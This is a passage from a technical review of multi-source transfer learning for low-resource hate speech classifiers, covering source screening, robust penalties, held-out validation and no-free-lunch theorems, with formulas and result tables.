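As with the truncated penalty, the theorem does not cover sources between the two groups. Collecting more target labels does not fix this, partly because the threshold has a minimum value. With $C_0=2$, a source that raises the loss by less than 0.02 should pass even when the developer has a very large number of labels.

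Even with the right sources, the theory guarantees an improvement only if the number of target labels is also small compared with $s\log p$. Beyond that point, the target-only model may be accurate enough that an admitted source no longer helps. For 20 relevant features out of 2,000 and ten sources, $s\log K$ is 46 and $s\log p$ is 152. The theory leaves out constants, so these are not exact limits on the number of labels, but the range between them is fairly narrow.

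### Simulations and county elections

The main simulation with unknown sources used those same numbers, with 200 examples in the target and in each source. In the useful sources, each coefficient differed from the target's by 0.01 or 0.02. The harmful sources relied on 40 features irrelevant to the target and gave almost no weight to the 20 that matter. Trans-GLM performed close to an oracle given the list of useful sources. Pooling all ten sources and then correcting did worse than the target-only model when few sources were useful, and matched the oracle when all of them were.

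Trans-GLM performed worse than the oracle in smaller simulations with larger contrasts, which Tian and Feng attribute to screening mistakes. None of the simulations included sources of intermediate quality, so they tested the method under conditions where it should work according to the theorem.

The real data were harder to separate into two groups. Tian and Feng predicted which party won each county in the 2020 US presidential election from features such as population and racial composition. Each of eight states was the target in turn, with 48 other states as sources. The table shows the percentage of test counties that each method got wrong, averaged over 500 random splits.

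| Target state | Target only | Blind pooling | Pooling and correction | Trans-GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | 4.8 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Georgia | 7.0 | 10.0 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Illinois | 5.7 | 7.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Michigan | 11.5 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Minnesota | 12.5 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 10.3 |
| Mississippi | 7.5 | 22.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| North Carolina | 15.6 | 12.7 | 9.7 | 9.3 |
| Virginia | 9.5 | 21.4 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

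Blind pooling caused negative transfer in four of the eight states and nearly tripled the error rate in Mississippi. Pooling followed by correction beat the target-only model in every state, even with all 48 sources included. Nearly all of the improvement came from the correction on target data, since screening the sources first lowered the error by another 0.4 points at most, and by less than 0.2 on average.

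### How many held-out posts a decision takes

Screening is hard with few labels because small test sets give noisy comparisons. Suppose two classifiers, one trained with a source and one without, disagree on a share $q$ of posts. On each of these posts exactly one of them is right. If their true accuracies are close, the measured difference in accuracy on $n$ held-out posts has a standard error of about

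$$\sqrt{q/n}.$$

With $q=0.1$ and 100 posts, this is 3.2 percentage points. A source that lowers accuracy by 3 points would therefore be hard to tell from a harmless one. A classifier trained with the harmful source would score at least as well as the target-only classifier on those 100 posts about one time in five.

A 3-point loss equals two standard errors when the standard error is 1.5 points, which requires about 440 posts. With that many posts, rejecting sources whose measured loss exceeds two standard errors would detect a true 3-point loss only about half the time, because the measured loss is as likely to fall below 3 points as above. Detecting it 80% of the time requires about 900 posts.

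These figures are for accuracy, and estimates of recall on rare classes are less precise. If 10 percent of posts are hateful, a sample of 100 contains about ten hateful posts, and each one the classifier misses lowers its recall by about ten points. Trans-GLM's loss accounts for the classifier's confidence, so it may reveal smaller differences than accuracy does, but a single confident mistake can dominate the average in a fold of 33 posts.

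Large losses are much easier to detect. If full pooling lowers the score by 16 points, as it did in macro-F1 for Malay in the fourteen-language study, and the classifiers disagree on 30 percent of posts, the loss would be about three standard errors with only 100 posts. A few dozen to a few hundred labels can therefore guard against large losses, but not against small ones.

A developer who has enough target labels to detect small losses may gain little from the sources. In Röttger and colleagues' experiments, English data no longer helped on average at around 500 target labels.

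### Trying many sources on the same posts

A developer who tests a dozen candidate sources on the same small test set will misjudge some of them by chance. In the example with 100 posts, if ten sources each lowered the score by 3 points, about two of them would look harmless.

Picking the best performer is also risky. Suppose thirteen sources have no effect, and each comparison has a standard error of 3.2 points. If the errors were independent, the top-scoring source would appear to gain about 5 points on average. The real figure would be lower because all the comparisons share a target-only baseline, but a developer could still easily mistake a lucky source for a good one. The $\log K$ in Tian and Feng's condition comes from the same problem. It grows slowly, so going from 10 sources to 100 only doubles it.

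The developer then needs fresh labelled posts to measure how well the chosen sources work, because the posts used to choose them tend to overstate the gain. Bokaei and colleagues' clusters have the same flaw because they were drawn from test scores.

Testing sources one at a time limits the number of comparisons, since thirteen sources have 8,191 non-empty combinations. But it misses interactions between sources, such as the drop in the Bengali score when Hindi was added to Urdu in the training data.

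### Choosing source languages for African tweets

The closest use of such tests in low-resource languages was for sentiment analysis. In *NLNDE at SemEval-2023 Task 12* (2023), Wang, Adel and colleagues chose source languages separately for each target language in a competition on tweets in African languages. They fine-tuned AfroXLM-R, a version of XLM-R adapted to African languages, and compared two ways of choosing among twelve languages.

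In forward selection, they trained on the target language plus one other and kept the other language if it raised the score by more than 5 percent. In backward selection, they started with 500 tweets from every language and removed one language at a time, keeping a language if its removal lowered the score by more than 5 percent. Both rules are stricter than Trans-GLM's because they drop a source unless it clearly helps, so a dropped language was not necessarily harmful.

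Forward selection dropped Xitsonga for every target, and dropped all eleven possible sources for Kinyarwanda and Yoruba. Backward selection kept Xitsonga for nine of the eleven other languages, but dropped Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Mozambican Portuguese for every target. Of the 132 pairs of target and source, forward selection kept 34 and backward selection kept 51. The two sets shared only 16 pairs, hardly more than the 13 or so expected by chance for sets of these sizes.

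Some disagreement between the methods is natural, since a language can help on its own but add nothing once ten others are in the pool. Noise may account for much of the rest. Wang and colleagues could not say which method was better.

The table shows overall weighted F1 on the test tweets. For the last column, the researchers first continued pretraining the encoder on unlabelled tweets from the competition.

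| Training data | AfroXLM-R | With further pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve languages | 48.4 | 70.7 |
| Languages of the same family | 61.8 | not tested |
| Target language only | 62.9 | 73.5 |
| Forward selection | 66.7 | 73.5 |
| Backward selection | 66.4 | 74.1 |

Blind pooling caused severe negative transfer, and grouping by language family still scored slightly below the target-only baseline. The two selection methods beat that baseline by 3.8 and 3.5 points. After further pretraining on unlabelled tweets, however, forward selection gained nothing and backward selection gained 0.6 points. That pretraining alone had raised the target-only score by more than ten points, far more than any choice of source languages did.

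The gains from selection were also larger on the development tweets, where both methods gained 5.2 points before further pretraining. Gains usually shrink when researchers choose sources on one set and test them on another. Wang and colleagues published only overall scores for these comparisons, so selection may have lowered the scores for some languages.

They also tried selection for Tigrinya, for which they had no training labels. Training on all twelve languages gave a score of 54, while training on only the three picked by backward selection (Mozambican Portuguese, Yoruba and Hausa) gave 67. Amharic, a close relative of Tigrinya, was not among the three. For Oromo, backward selection raised the score by less than two points, and forward selection lowered it by more than three. Scoring the candidate sources still required some labelled tweets in Tigrinya and Oromo.

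The method is expensive as well. Each type of selection takes 144 experiments for twelve languages, or 720 training runs with five random seeds.

### Requiring evidence of a gain

Trans-GLM keeps a source unless it clearly hurts performance. *When to Transfer* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin, 2025) reverses this default for linear models. Its method starts with a model trained on the target data alone and adds source data only when doing so is expected to improve the model.

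The method adds source data in chunks. In its greedy version, it considers one chunk from each source in every round and picks the most promising, so it also decides how much of each source to use. Let $\Delta(n)$ be the reduction in prediction error on the target from adding $n$ source examples. The method estimates this gain and its variance from the data, and keeps adding examples only while

$$\hat\Delta(n)-\alpha\sqrt{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat\Delta(n))}>0.$$

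$\alpha$ controls how cautious the method is. For regression, the estimate uses a formula for the two parts of the error, noise and bias, instead of a direct comparison on held-out labels. This can reduce the number of labels needed if the linear model is right. For classification, the formula also uses the probability that each validation example is positive, which the developer has to estimate.

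Cherkaoui and colleagues prove a guarantee against negative transfer, but for a much stricter test than the one they use in their experiments. To limit the risk of wrongly accepting a source to 5 percent, the estimated gain has to exceed about 4.4 standard deviations. They considered this too conservative and set the threshold, $\alpha$, to 0.01 standard deviations in all their experiments. By the same formula, that limits the risk only to 99.99 percent, which is practically no protection. The experiments therefore don't show how the test with the guarantee performs.

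On simulated data, the lenient rule never did worse than the target-only model on average, and it stopped borrowing when the source became too different or too noisy. On two real regression datasets, most methods performed about the same, and the main benefit was avoiding large losses. The method typically needed about 50 target examples for validation. It worked better for regression than for classification, which makes it less promising for a safety classifier.

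### Separation measured by loss

Tian and Feng's conditions compare parameters, which can mislead when features are correlated. Kim and Park (2026), in *Transfer Learning in High-dimensional Ising Models*, instead state the separation in terms of loss on the target. An Ising model describes how yes-or-no variables depend on one another, such as which gene mutations tend to occur together. Fitting one amounts to running a logistic regression of each variable on all the others.

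Imagine pooling the target with source $s$ in their actual proportions, but with unlimited data. Kim and Park define $\mathcal{E}(s)$ as the resulting increase in expected loss on the target, compared with the target's own best parameters. It measures only the bias from the source, since unlimited data would remove the noise. Informative sources are those for which $\mathcal{E}(s)$ is below a certain level. The theorem says that screening finds exactly these sources, with a probability that approaches one, under three conditions:

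- There is a clear gap in $\mathcal{E}(s)$ between the informative sources and the others.
- The held-out losses are close to their expected values.
- The threshold falls inside the gap.

A developer cannot check the first condition without already knowing the sources' true effects. The last condition is also a strong assumption, because the method computes its threshold from the target-only losses on only two folds. The threshold is close to zero if the folds are equally difficult, but it can be large if one is harder by chance.

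Kim and Park simulated 160 target examples with 200 variables each, and twelve sources of 300 examples each. The harmful sources had a different network structure from the target, so they were again easy to tell apart. Screening gave results close to the oracle's, while pooling every source could increase the error.

They then predicted mutations in 200 genes, using each type of cancer with at least 20 samples as a target. Screening the sources gave lower error than training on the target alone across the cancer types. Using all the sources was less reliable and mostly did worse than screening. Each held-out sample here provides 200 yes-or-no predictions, so even a small fold gives more evidence about a source than the same number of labelled posts would.

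### Selecting single examples from a source

All these methods except Cherkaoui's accept or reject a whole source, and even Cherkaoui's does not distinguish between examples within a chunk. They are poorly suited to a mixed source, such as a hate speech dataset whose labels match the target's for threats but not for personal insults.

Xing, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Source-Level Transfer*, select individual examples for quantile regression, which predicts a chosen quantile of an outcome, such as the median. Let $\beta_0$ be the target's parameters and $\beta_k$ those of source $k$. For the median, the method keeps a source example with features $x$ and outcome $y$ if

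$$|x\cdot(\beta_k-\beta_0)|\le M \quad\text{and}\quad |y-x\cdot\beta_0|\le A/2.$$

The first condition requires the source and target models to make similar predictions for the example, and the second requires the example's outcome to be close to the target model's prediction. The constants $M$ and $A$ set how close each match must be. Keeping only these examples would distort the estimate, so the method weights each one to correct for this. It keeps fewer examples the further the source's parameters are from the target's, but a distant source can still contribute some.

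The method must first estimate all these parameters. It splits every dataset into three parts, uses different parts for the initial estimates and the final fit, and rotates their roles so that it uses every example.

Xing and colleagues compared the sample-level method with Trans-SQR, which selects whole sources, pools them with the target and then corrects the result using target data. The table shows the average error in the estimated coefficients for the median, with 300 target examples and 450 from each source. In the first three rows, neither method had to work out what to transfer, because Trans-SQR used the single source in full and the sample-level method was given the ideal selection and weights.

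| Sources | Target only | Trans-SQR | Sample-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, contrast 0.5 | 0.568 | 0.337 | 0.283 |
| One, contrast 2.5 | 0.568 | 0.470 | 0.372 |
| One, contrast 7.0 | 0.568 | 0.867 | 0.494 |
| Ten, selected from data | 0.568 | 0.425 | 0.366 |
| Twenty, selected from data | 0.568 | 0.421 | 0.345 |

With a contrast of 7.0, Trans-SQR did much worse than the target-only model, even after its correction. Trans-SQR had to use the source in this test, so the result doesn't show that screening failed. When it screened the sources itself, it beat the target-only model. The sample-level method also had an advantage in these simulations, because Xing and colleagues chose $M$ and $A$ by average performance over the simulated datasets, which a developer could not do.

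Screening did fail on real data. Xing and colleagues predicted the activity of one gene from 1,270 others, using each of nine types of brain tissue in turn as the target and 19 other tissues as sources. For several of the nine targets, Trans-SQR had a higher error than the target-only model. The sample-level method had a lower error than either of them for every target, at all three quantiles tested.

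The formulas do not carry over directly to a safety classifier, because a yes-or-no label has no distance from the predicted value in the same sense. A simpler version is the label check suggested earlier for retrieved posts, which keeps a post only if its label agrees with those of the closest target posts. With only 20 target posts, a mistaken or unusual label could make the check discard dozens of useful examples. A classifier trained on those 20 posts would also screen posts poorly, since it might reject examples of hate that it had not yet learned to recognise.

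## Limiting how far any source can pull the result

A method that sorts sources into good and bad will sometimes misclassify them, especially borderline ones. Developers can instead keep every source but limit its effect, so that a mistake can't do much harm. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (Duan and Wang, 2023) does this with a penalty. Developers can also train a model on target data alone and use it if it does better than the pooled model on held-out target posts.

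### A penalty with a limited pull

Duan and Wang give each of $m$ datasets its own parameters $\theta_j$ and add a common centre $\beta$. The target is simply one of the datasets. When all have $n$ examples, the method chooses the parameters and the centre together to minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[f_j(\theta_j)+\lambda\|\theta_j-\beta\|\right],$$

where $f_j$ is the average training loss on dataset $j$ and $\|\theta_j-\beta\|$ is the ordinary distance between the parameters and the centre. As with the truncated penalty, setting $\lambda$ to zero gives separate models, and a very large $\lambda$ gives blind pooling.

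The penalty limits the pull because it uses the distance itself, not its square. Moving $\theta_j$ one unit further from the centre adds $\lambda$ to the penalty, however far apart the two already are. If the slope of the dataset's own loss steepens by at least $\rho$ per unit of distance from its best fit, it offsets this constant pull within $\lambda/\rho$ of that best fit, so the estimate stays within that range wherever the centre is. The pull of a squared penalty grows in proportion to the distance, so a sufficiently distant centre can move the estimate any distance.

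Suppose a target dataset and four source datasets each have 100 measurements with variance 1, so each mean has a standard error of 0.1. The target's mean is 0, and three of the sources have means of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The table shows the target's estimate for different means of the fourth source. $\lambda$ is 0.2 and $f_j$ is half the mean squared error, so no estimate can move more than 0.2 from its dataset's mean. The squared penalty is set to move each estimate halfway to the pooled mean.

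| Mean of fifth dataset | Blind pooling | Squared penalty | Unsquared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 2.06 | 1.03 | 0.125 |

Under the unsquared penalty, raising the fifth mean above about 0.33 doesn't change the estimate further. The source still has some influence, since the estimate would be 0.075 without it. A penalty that excluded the source entirely would remove this influence too. If all four sources had means of 10, pooling would give 8, the squared penalty 4 and the unsquared penalty 0.2.

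The squared penalty gives the James–Stein estimator when its strength is chosen suitably from the data. With four or more datasets, this estimator's total expected squared error is always lower than that of the separate means. But Duan and Wang point out that it can do much worse on individual datasets far from the rest.

### Gains and losses at different limits

The choice of $\lambda$ determines how much the target can gain and how much it can lose. This is easy to calculate for a small target whose sources are very large and agree with one another, because the centre is then almost exactly the sources' mean. The table shows the target's expected squared error, with the target-only error set to 1.

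| Limit, in standard errors of the target mean | Sources match the target | Sources very far away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 5.00 |

The penalty can therefore cause negative transfer at any positive $\lambda$, but the resulting increase in error has a known maximum. If the pull is limited to half a standard error, squared error can rise by at most 25 percent and could fall by as much as 58 percent.

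The theory uses a much larger limit. For one-parameter problems, Duan and Wang prove their guarantee with

$$\lambda=6\sqrt{\frac{2(\log m+t)}{n}},$$

where $t$ is at least 2 and a higher value makes the guarantee more certain. For five datasets of 100 measurements, this is at least 1.6, or 16 standard errors. If the sources were very far away, the squared error would be about 260 times that of the target alone. The guarantee describes how the error shrinks as data accumulate, and it allows a large constant factor. In their experiments the researchers chose the constant by cross-validation.

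### The error bound

Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the datasets are outliers, whose parameters can be anything, and the parameters of all the others lie within a distance $\delta$ of some common point. With $d$ parameters per dataset and $\lambda$ of the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$, the squared error for each of the similar datasets is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d}{mn}+\min\left(\delta^2,\frac{d}{n}\right)+\varepsilon^2\frac{d}{n},$$

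leaving out logarithmic factors.

The target-only rate is $d/n$. If all datasets share the same parameters, the error falls to $d/(mn)$, the same as with pooling. Differences between the similar datasets add $\delta^2$, capped at the target-only rate. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the datasets are outliers, they add $\varepsilon^2$ times the target-only rate, or 4 percent of it when a fifth are outliers. If the target is itself an outlier, its error is still of order $d/n$.

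The method does not require $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$ as inputs. Duan and Wang also prove that, in the worst case, no method can achieve a lower order of error averaged over all datasets, even if it is given both values.

However, a developer cannot tell from the data how much the sources helped, because the estimate of $\delta$ is about as noisy as the differences that determine whether pooling improves the classifier. The same problem arose in the earlier example of a single mean.

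### A small target among large sources

The bound above assumes datasets of equal size. When sizes differ, Duan and Wang weight each dataset by its number of examples $n_j$ and set its penalty to $c\sqrt{d/n_j}$, with the same $c$ for all. A target with 100 posts can then move about nine times as far as a source with 9,000, which makes sense because the target's own estimate is much noisier.

The theory fits this case poorly, though. It requires the size of the smallest dataset, $n$, to exceed $C\,d\,\log n\,\log m$, where $d$ is the number of features, $m$ is the number of datasets and $C$ is an unspecified constant. With fourteen languages and the 1,024 features of a typical encoder, the target would need about 28,000 labelled posts even if $C$ were 1. With ten features, it would need about 130.

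The bound also multiplies each dataset's distance from the common point by $\sqrt{n_j}$, so small differences between large sources can raise it substantially. For example, with ten parameters, a target with 100 examples and thirteen sources with 9,000 each, the target-only rate is 0.1, ignoring constants. The bound is about 0.009 if every source lies 0.01 from the common point and 0.036 if every source lies 0.02 away. Beyond a distance of about 0.033, the bound is no better than the target-only rate.

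This bound is probably too pessimistic. If the target and all the sources lie within 0.04 of a common point, blind pooling has a bias of at most 0.08 when estimating means. Its squared error would be below 0.007, compared with 0.1 using the target alone. The method may well work in such cases, although the bound does not guarantee it.

### Thirty volunteers with smartphones

Duan and Wang first simulated 30 linear regressions with 200 examples and 50 features each. When the datasets were similar, their penalty method gave the same results as pooling. As the datasets became less similar, pooling quickly got worse, while their method never did worse than training a separate model on each dataset. When 20 percent of the datasets were unrelated to the rest, their method still did well on the similar ones, and its errors on the unrelated ones were comparable to those of separate models. All the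 datasets were the same size, so the simulations do not test how the method works on a small target dataset.

The real data came from 30 volunteers who wore smartphones at the waist. The task was to tell from the sensor readings whether a volunteer was sitting. Each volunteer's data formed one dataset of 225 to 328 training examples, and the researchers reduced the features to 100. Models trained separately for each volunteer had an error rate of 1.95 percent. The table shows three ways of sharing data, each with and without the penalty that gives every volunteer their own parameters.

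| Way of sharing | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 3.48% | 1.12% |
| One model per cluster of volunteers | 2.15% | 0.84% |
| Parameters mixed from a few shared patterns | 1.30% | 0.80% |

Pooling had nearly twice the error of separate models, but with the penalty it had less error than they did. Clusters chosen during training also did slightly worse than separate models until the researchers added the penalty. These results are averages over all the volunteers, so the method may still have made predictions worse for some of them.

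### Measuring distance by predictions

The limit $\lambda/\rho$ is useful only if $\rho$ is not too small. When features are correlated, large changes in some parameters hardly affect the predictions, so the loss is nearly flat in those directions and $\rho$ is close to zero. If an encoder outputs 1,024 numbers scaled to a vector of length 1, $\rho$ is at most about 1/1,024 for linear regression, and the factor of $1/\rho^2$ in the error bound is at least a million.

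Kim (2026), in *Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds*, removes this problem by changing how the penalty measures distance. For a dataset with inputs $x_{ji}$, the penalty becomes

$$\lambda\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_{ji}\cdot(\theta_j-\beta)\right)^2}.$$

This is the typical difference between the scores that $\theta_j$ and $\beta$ give to the dataset's own examples. Two classification layers with different parameters but nearly identical scores now count as close, which avoids the problem that correlated encoder features cause for the truncated penalty.

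Kim calls a method safe if the prediction error for each dataset is at most of the order of $d/n$, up to logarithmic factors, however unrelated the other datasets are. The theorem allows a constant factor and a logarithm, so it is weaker than the paper's summary that the method does no worse than separate training. A similar theorem covers logistic regression if the parameters and scores stay within known limits. The guarantee is of little use when the target-only rate is poor. With 1,024 features and 100 posts, for example, $d/n$ is about 10, which hardly limits the error.

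A guaranteed gain from the sources also depends on the constant $B$, which compares how strongly any combination of features appears in one dataset with its average strength across the similar datasets. If Malay posts contain many features that are rare in the other languages, $B$ is large and the guaranteed gain shrinks or disappears.

For unequal sizes, the part of Kim's bound that corresponds to pooling is

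$$\frac{n^{*}}{n_0}\cdot\frac{Bd}{N},$$

where $n_0$ is the size of the target, $n^{*}$ that of the largest similar dataset and $N$ the total for all similar datasets. In the example with thirteen sources of 9,000 and $B=1$, this is 0.0077, about a thirteenth of the target-only rate. Each source of 9,000 examples thus counts for no more than one of 100. If one source dominates, the guaranteed gain nearly vanishes. In the raw hate speech collection, where 58 percent of the posts are English, the bound would improve on the target-only rate by a factor of 1.7 at most.

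In Kim's simulations with 10 percent outliers, the new penalty's average error ranged from 0.014 to 0.026 as the similar datasets moved apart, while every other method's error stayed above 0.041. Training a separate model on each dataset, the target-only baseline, was usually best for the outliers themselves. It was also best overall when half of the datasets were outliers and $B$ was large, with the new penalty close behind.

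Kim also used the smartphone data, this time to detect standing and with all 561 features. The error rate was 1.25 percent with the new penalty, 4.67 percent with separate models and 7.61 percent with pooling. Duan and Wang's penalty had an error rate of 5.24 percent, which is negative transfer because it is higher than with separate models. Each volunteer had only about 275 training examples, so the data did not meet the conditions of their theorem.

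Kim's theory doesn't explain the large gain from the new penalty either. The estimate of $B$ was about 30, the highest value possible with 30 datasets, and at that value the bound is no better than the target-only rate. The separate models may have been a weak baseline, because they apparently had no penalty on the size of their parameters, and such a penalty usually helps when features outnumber examples.

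### Letting held-out posts choose

The simplest safeguard works with any training method:

1. Set aside some of the labelled target posts.
2. Train one classifier on the remaining target posts alone.
3. Train another on the same posts plus the sources.
4. Test both on the posts set aside and use the better one.

Let $R_0$ and $R_1$ be the true error rates of the two classifiers. A wrong choice is possible only if the held-out posts misjudge the difference between them, and the loss cannot be larger than that misjudgement. With $n$ held-out posts, and classifiers that disagree on a share $q$ of all posts, the misjudgement averages at most $\sqrt{q/n}$. The expected error rate of the chosen classifier is therefore at most

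$$\min(R_0,R_1)+\sqrt{\frac{q}{n}}.$$

With 100 held-out posts and 10 percent disagreement, as in the earlier example, this validation cost is 3.2 percentage points.

The average loss is usually much smaller than this. If the measured difference is normally distributed, the average loss is at most about 0.17 times the validation cost, or half a point with 100 posts. The average loss is largest when one classifier is truly 2.4 points better. The developer then picks the wrong one 23 percent of the time, losing 2.4 points each time.

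Setting posts aside also leaves fewer for training. Going from 200 target labels to 100 lowered the scores of Röttger and colleagues' single-language models by eight points, and a developer who holds out half of 200 posts is guaranteed only roughly the performance of a model trained on 100. Retraining the chosen classifier on all 200 would probably recover most of the difference, but the guarantee does not cover the retrained model.

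### Transferring from a model instead of a dataset

In *Black-Box Knowledge Transfer across Distinct Feature Sets*, Kwon and Ham (2026) use the same validation argument for squared error. Their source is an existing model that users can query but not inspect, and its inputs differ from the target's. They train a network to reproduce the source's predictions from the target's inputs, using unlabelled examples that have both kinds of input. They then learn a correction from labelled target data and use held-out labels to decide whether to apply it. For a safety classifier, the source could be an English classifier, and the unlabelled examples could be Malay posts paired with their English translations.

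Kwon and Ham prove that validation adds error of at most the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is now the number of labelled target examples. But their method chooses only between the transferred model with and without the correction, so it cannot fall back on a target-only model. If the transferred model is wrong in complicated ways, the correction has to undo its mistakes as well as learn the target, which could be harder than training a new model. A developer could add a target-only model as a third candidate, since the validation argument also works for three candidates, with a slightly larger bound on the added error.

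The validation term in the guarantee matters most when labels are plentiful. It scales as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so going from 100 labels to 10,000 divides it by 10. A simple target-only model's squared error may shrink like $1/n$, which falls by a factor of 100. The validation term can then exceed any possible gain from transfer. Kwon and Ham note that their bounds do not show which method is better in such cases.

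In every simulated setting with 400 labels, their method did at least as well on average as a network trained on the labels alone. They also used models built for two older satellite sensors to help estimate chlorophyll in seawater from a new sensor, for which they had 198 labelled measurements. Transfer from either model gave a lower average error than training on the labels alone, and combining the two worked best.

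Held-out target posts can also set the strength of a penalty. The list of values should include $\lambda=0$, which gives the target-only model. In their smartphone experiments, Duan and Wang chose the constant by cross-validation from values starting at 0.05, and so did Kim. In Kim's test, Duan and Wang's penalty did worse than separate models, which cross-validation could have chosen if the list had included zero. Duan and Wang's procedure also picks the constant with the lowest average error over all datasets, but a developer with a single target should judge it on that target alone.

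## What no screening method can guarantee

A developer can avoid large losses from bad sources by comparing a pooled classifier with a target-only one on held-out posts. But no method can always find the good sources and get their full benefit, even when the target and all the sources agree on which classifier is best. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, proved this for sources with little data, and Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, removed that limit.

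### Excess risk, transfer exponent and label noise

Excess risk is a classifier's error rate minus that of the best possible classifier of the same type. If the best possible XLM-R classifier mislabels 10 percent of Malay posts and the trained one mislabels 13 percent, the excess risk is 3 percentage points.

The transfer exponent relates excess risk on a source to excess risk on the target. A source $P$ has transfer exponent $\rho$ with respect to a target $D$ if, for some constant $C$, every classifier $h$ satisfies

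$$\mathcal{E}_D(h)\le C\,\mathcal{E}_P(h)^{1/\rho}.$$

If $C=1$ and a classifier has an excess risk of 1 percent on the source, its excess risk on the target is at most 1 percent when $\rho=1$ and at most 10 percent when $\rho=2$. The exponent can be high when the source has few posts of a kind that is common in the target, because a classifier can get all of those wrong and still do well on the source. Roughly, $n$ source posts are as useful as $n^{1/\rho}$ target posts, so 9,000 source posts are equivalent to 9,000 target posts if $\rho=1$, about 95 if $\rho=2$ and about 21 if $\rho=3$. The exponent can also differ when the source and target are swapped, which fits the uneven transfer between Arabic and Persian.

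The noise condition limits how often a classifier can differ from the best one, $h^*$, given its excess risk:

$$P(h\ne h^*)\le C\,\mathcal{E}_P(h)^{\beta}.$$

With $C=1$ and an excess risk of 1 percent, the two can differ on up to 1 percent of posts if $\beta=1$, up to 10 percent if $\beta=1/2$, and any share if $\beta=0$. Values below 1 arise when annotators split almost evenly on some posts, because misclassifying those posts barely reduces accuracy. If the majority is always at least 55 to 45, for example, then $\beta$ is 1. The excess risk from $n$ posts generally shrinks like $n^{-1/(2-\beta)}$, so 100 times as much data divides it by 100 if $\beta=1$ but only by 10 if $\beta=0$.

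### A few clean sources among many noisy ones

An example with invented numbers illustrates the 2020 proof. Suppose a classifier must learn that insults to individuals are harmful, from sources that each contain five such insults. In 100 clean sources, every insult is labelled harmful. In a million noisy sources, annotators choose "harmful" 50.001 percent of the time. The correct label is therefore the more likely one in every source, but only barely in the noisy ones.

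A clean source has five identical labels, but so does about one noisy source in 16, by chance. That makes roughly 62,500 noisy sources, about half with five "harmful" labels and half with five "harmless" ones. The sizes of these two groups typically differ by around 250 in either direction, while the clean sources shift the difference by only 100. The sources therefore give little evidence about the right answer, even to a learner who knows exactly how many of each type there are.

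The target data don't guarantee the right answer either. Suppose 50 of the 100 target posts insult individuals, and the target's annotators call 52.5 percent of such insults harmful. A learner using only these posts will be wrong about whether the annotators call most such insults harmful about 36 percent of the time. Even the best possible learner that also uses the sources is wrong about 29 percent of the time, and adding more noisy sources brings this closer to 36. A learner told which sources are clean would be right every time with just one clean source.

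In the theorem, an adaptive method is one that has to judge the sources from the data alone. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that for any such method there are cases in which its excess risk is at least of the order of

$$n_D^{-1/(2-\beta)},$$

where $n_D$ is the number of target posts. This is the rate for the target data alone. In the same cases, a learner that knows how the sources rank can reach any desired accuracy, given enough sources.

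The proof works only if each source has fewer than $2/\beta-1$ posts, which means at most two for $\beta=1/2$ and at most 18 for $\beta=0.1$. This limit exists because the disputed kind of post is rare in the noisy sources when $\beta$ is above zero. A larger dataset made up entirely of such posts, all with the same label, would almost certainly be clean, so the learner could spot it.

### How a ranking solves the problem

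The informed learner needs only the order of the sources from most to least relevant, not the transfer exponents themselves. With 13 sources and a target, it can consider 14 pools, each made by adding the next dataset on the list, instead of thousands of combinations.

Hanneke and Kpotufe's procedure doesn't have to choose among these pools. For each pool, it keeps every classifier whose error there is close enough to the lowest found that sampling error could explain the difference. It then returns any classifier kept for all the pools. The best classifier is very probably kept for all of them, so the procedure is unlikely to have nothing to return. Any classifier it returns also did well on the most useful pool, whichever that was, and this is enough to guarantee nearly the best possible rate.

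An approximate ranking of sources can be enough. If the best pool consists of the target and the three closest of thirteen sources, mixing up the order of those three does no harm, and neither does mixing up the other ten. The ranking does harm when it puts a bad source ahead of one that belongs in the best pool.

### Removing the limit on data per source

Hanneke and Kpotufe left open the possibility that more posts per source would help, by letting a learner compare large datasets and work out which ones are good. Hanneke and Xu ruled this out by making the good sources, which they call fair, noisy too. The target has the same distribution as a fair source.

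Their construction needs at least ten billion sources when $\beta=1/2$ and each source has ten posts (more than the earlier proof allows). About 4.6 million of those sources are fair. In a fair source, 2 percent of posts are of the disputed kind, and annotators label these correctly 50.25 percent of the time. In a noisy source, 0.04 percent are of that kind, and annotators label them correctly 50.005 percent of the time. Most sources of either type contain no disputed posts, so a single dataset provides almost no evidence of its type.

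A learner told which sources are fair can take a majority vote among the disputed posts from those sources. By a rough calculation, it picks the wrong label less than one time in a million. Blind pooling, which takes a majority vote over all the sources, picks the wrong label about 8 percent of the time. Another adaptive method could do somewhat better at this size. But Hanneke and Xu prove that, as the numbers grow, no adaptive method can match the informed learner's rate, and that blind pooling is already close to the best adaptive rate in this construction.

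Larger datasets do make the types easier to tell apart, but enough additional sources cancel this out. The number required is at least

$$N=n^{n\beta/(1-\beta)}$$

for $n$ posts per source. With $\beta=1/2$, this is ten billion for ten posts and $10^{200}$ for 100 posts.

### Avoiding harm and securing the gain

Both theorems concern how much gain a method misses compared with a learner that has extra information. Neither shows that an adaptive method must do worse than the target-only baseline. In the 2020 theorem, the lower bound on the error is the target-only rate, so a method that ignores every source achieves it.

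In the 2026 construction, an adaptive method gains a great deal from the sources, though its excess risk remains well above that of a method that pools only the fair ones. There are no target posts, but ten posts from a fair source are equivalent to ten from the target. Ignoring constants, the worst-case excess risk with ten such posts alone is about 0.2. The limit for an adaptive method is 0.0001, and the rate for pooling only the fair sources is about 0.000008. Picking the wrong label in this example adds only one error per 10,000 posts.

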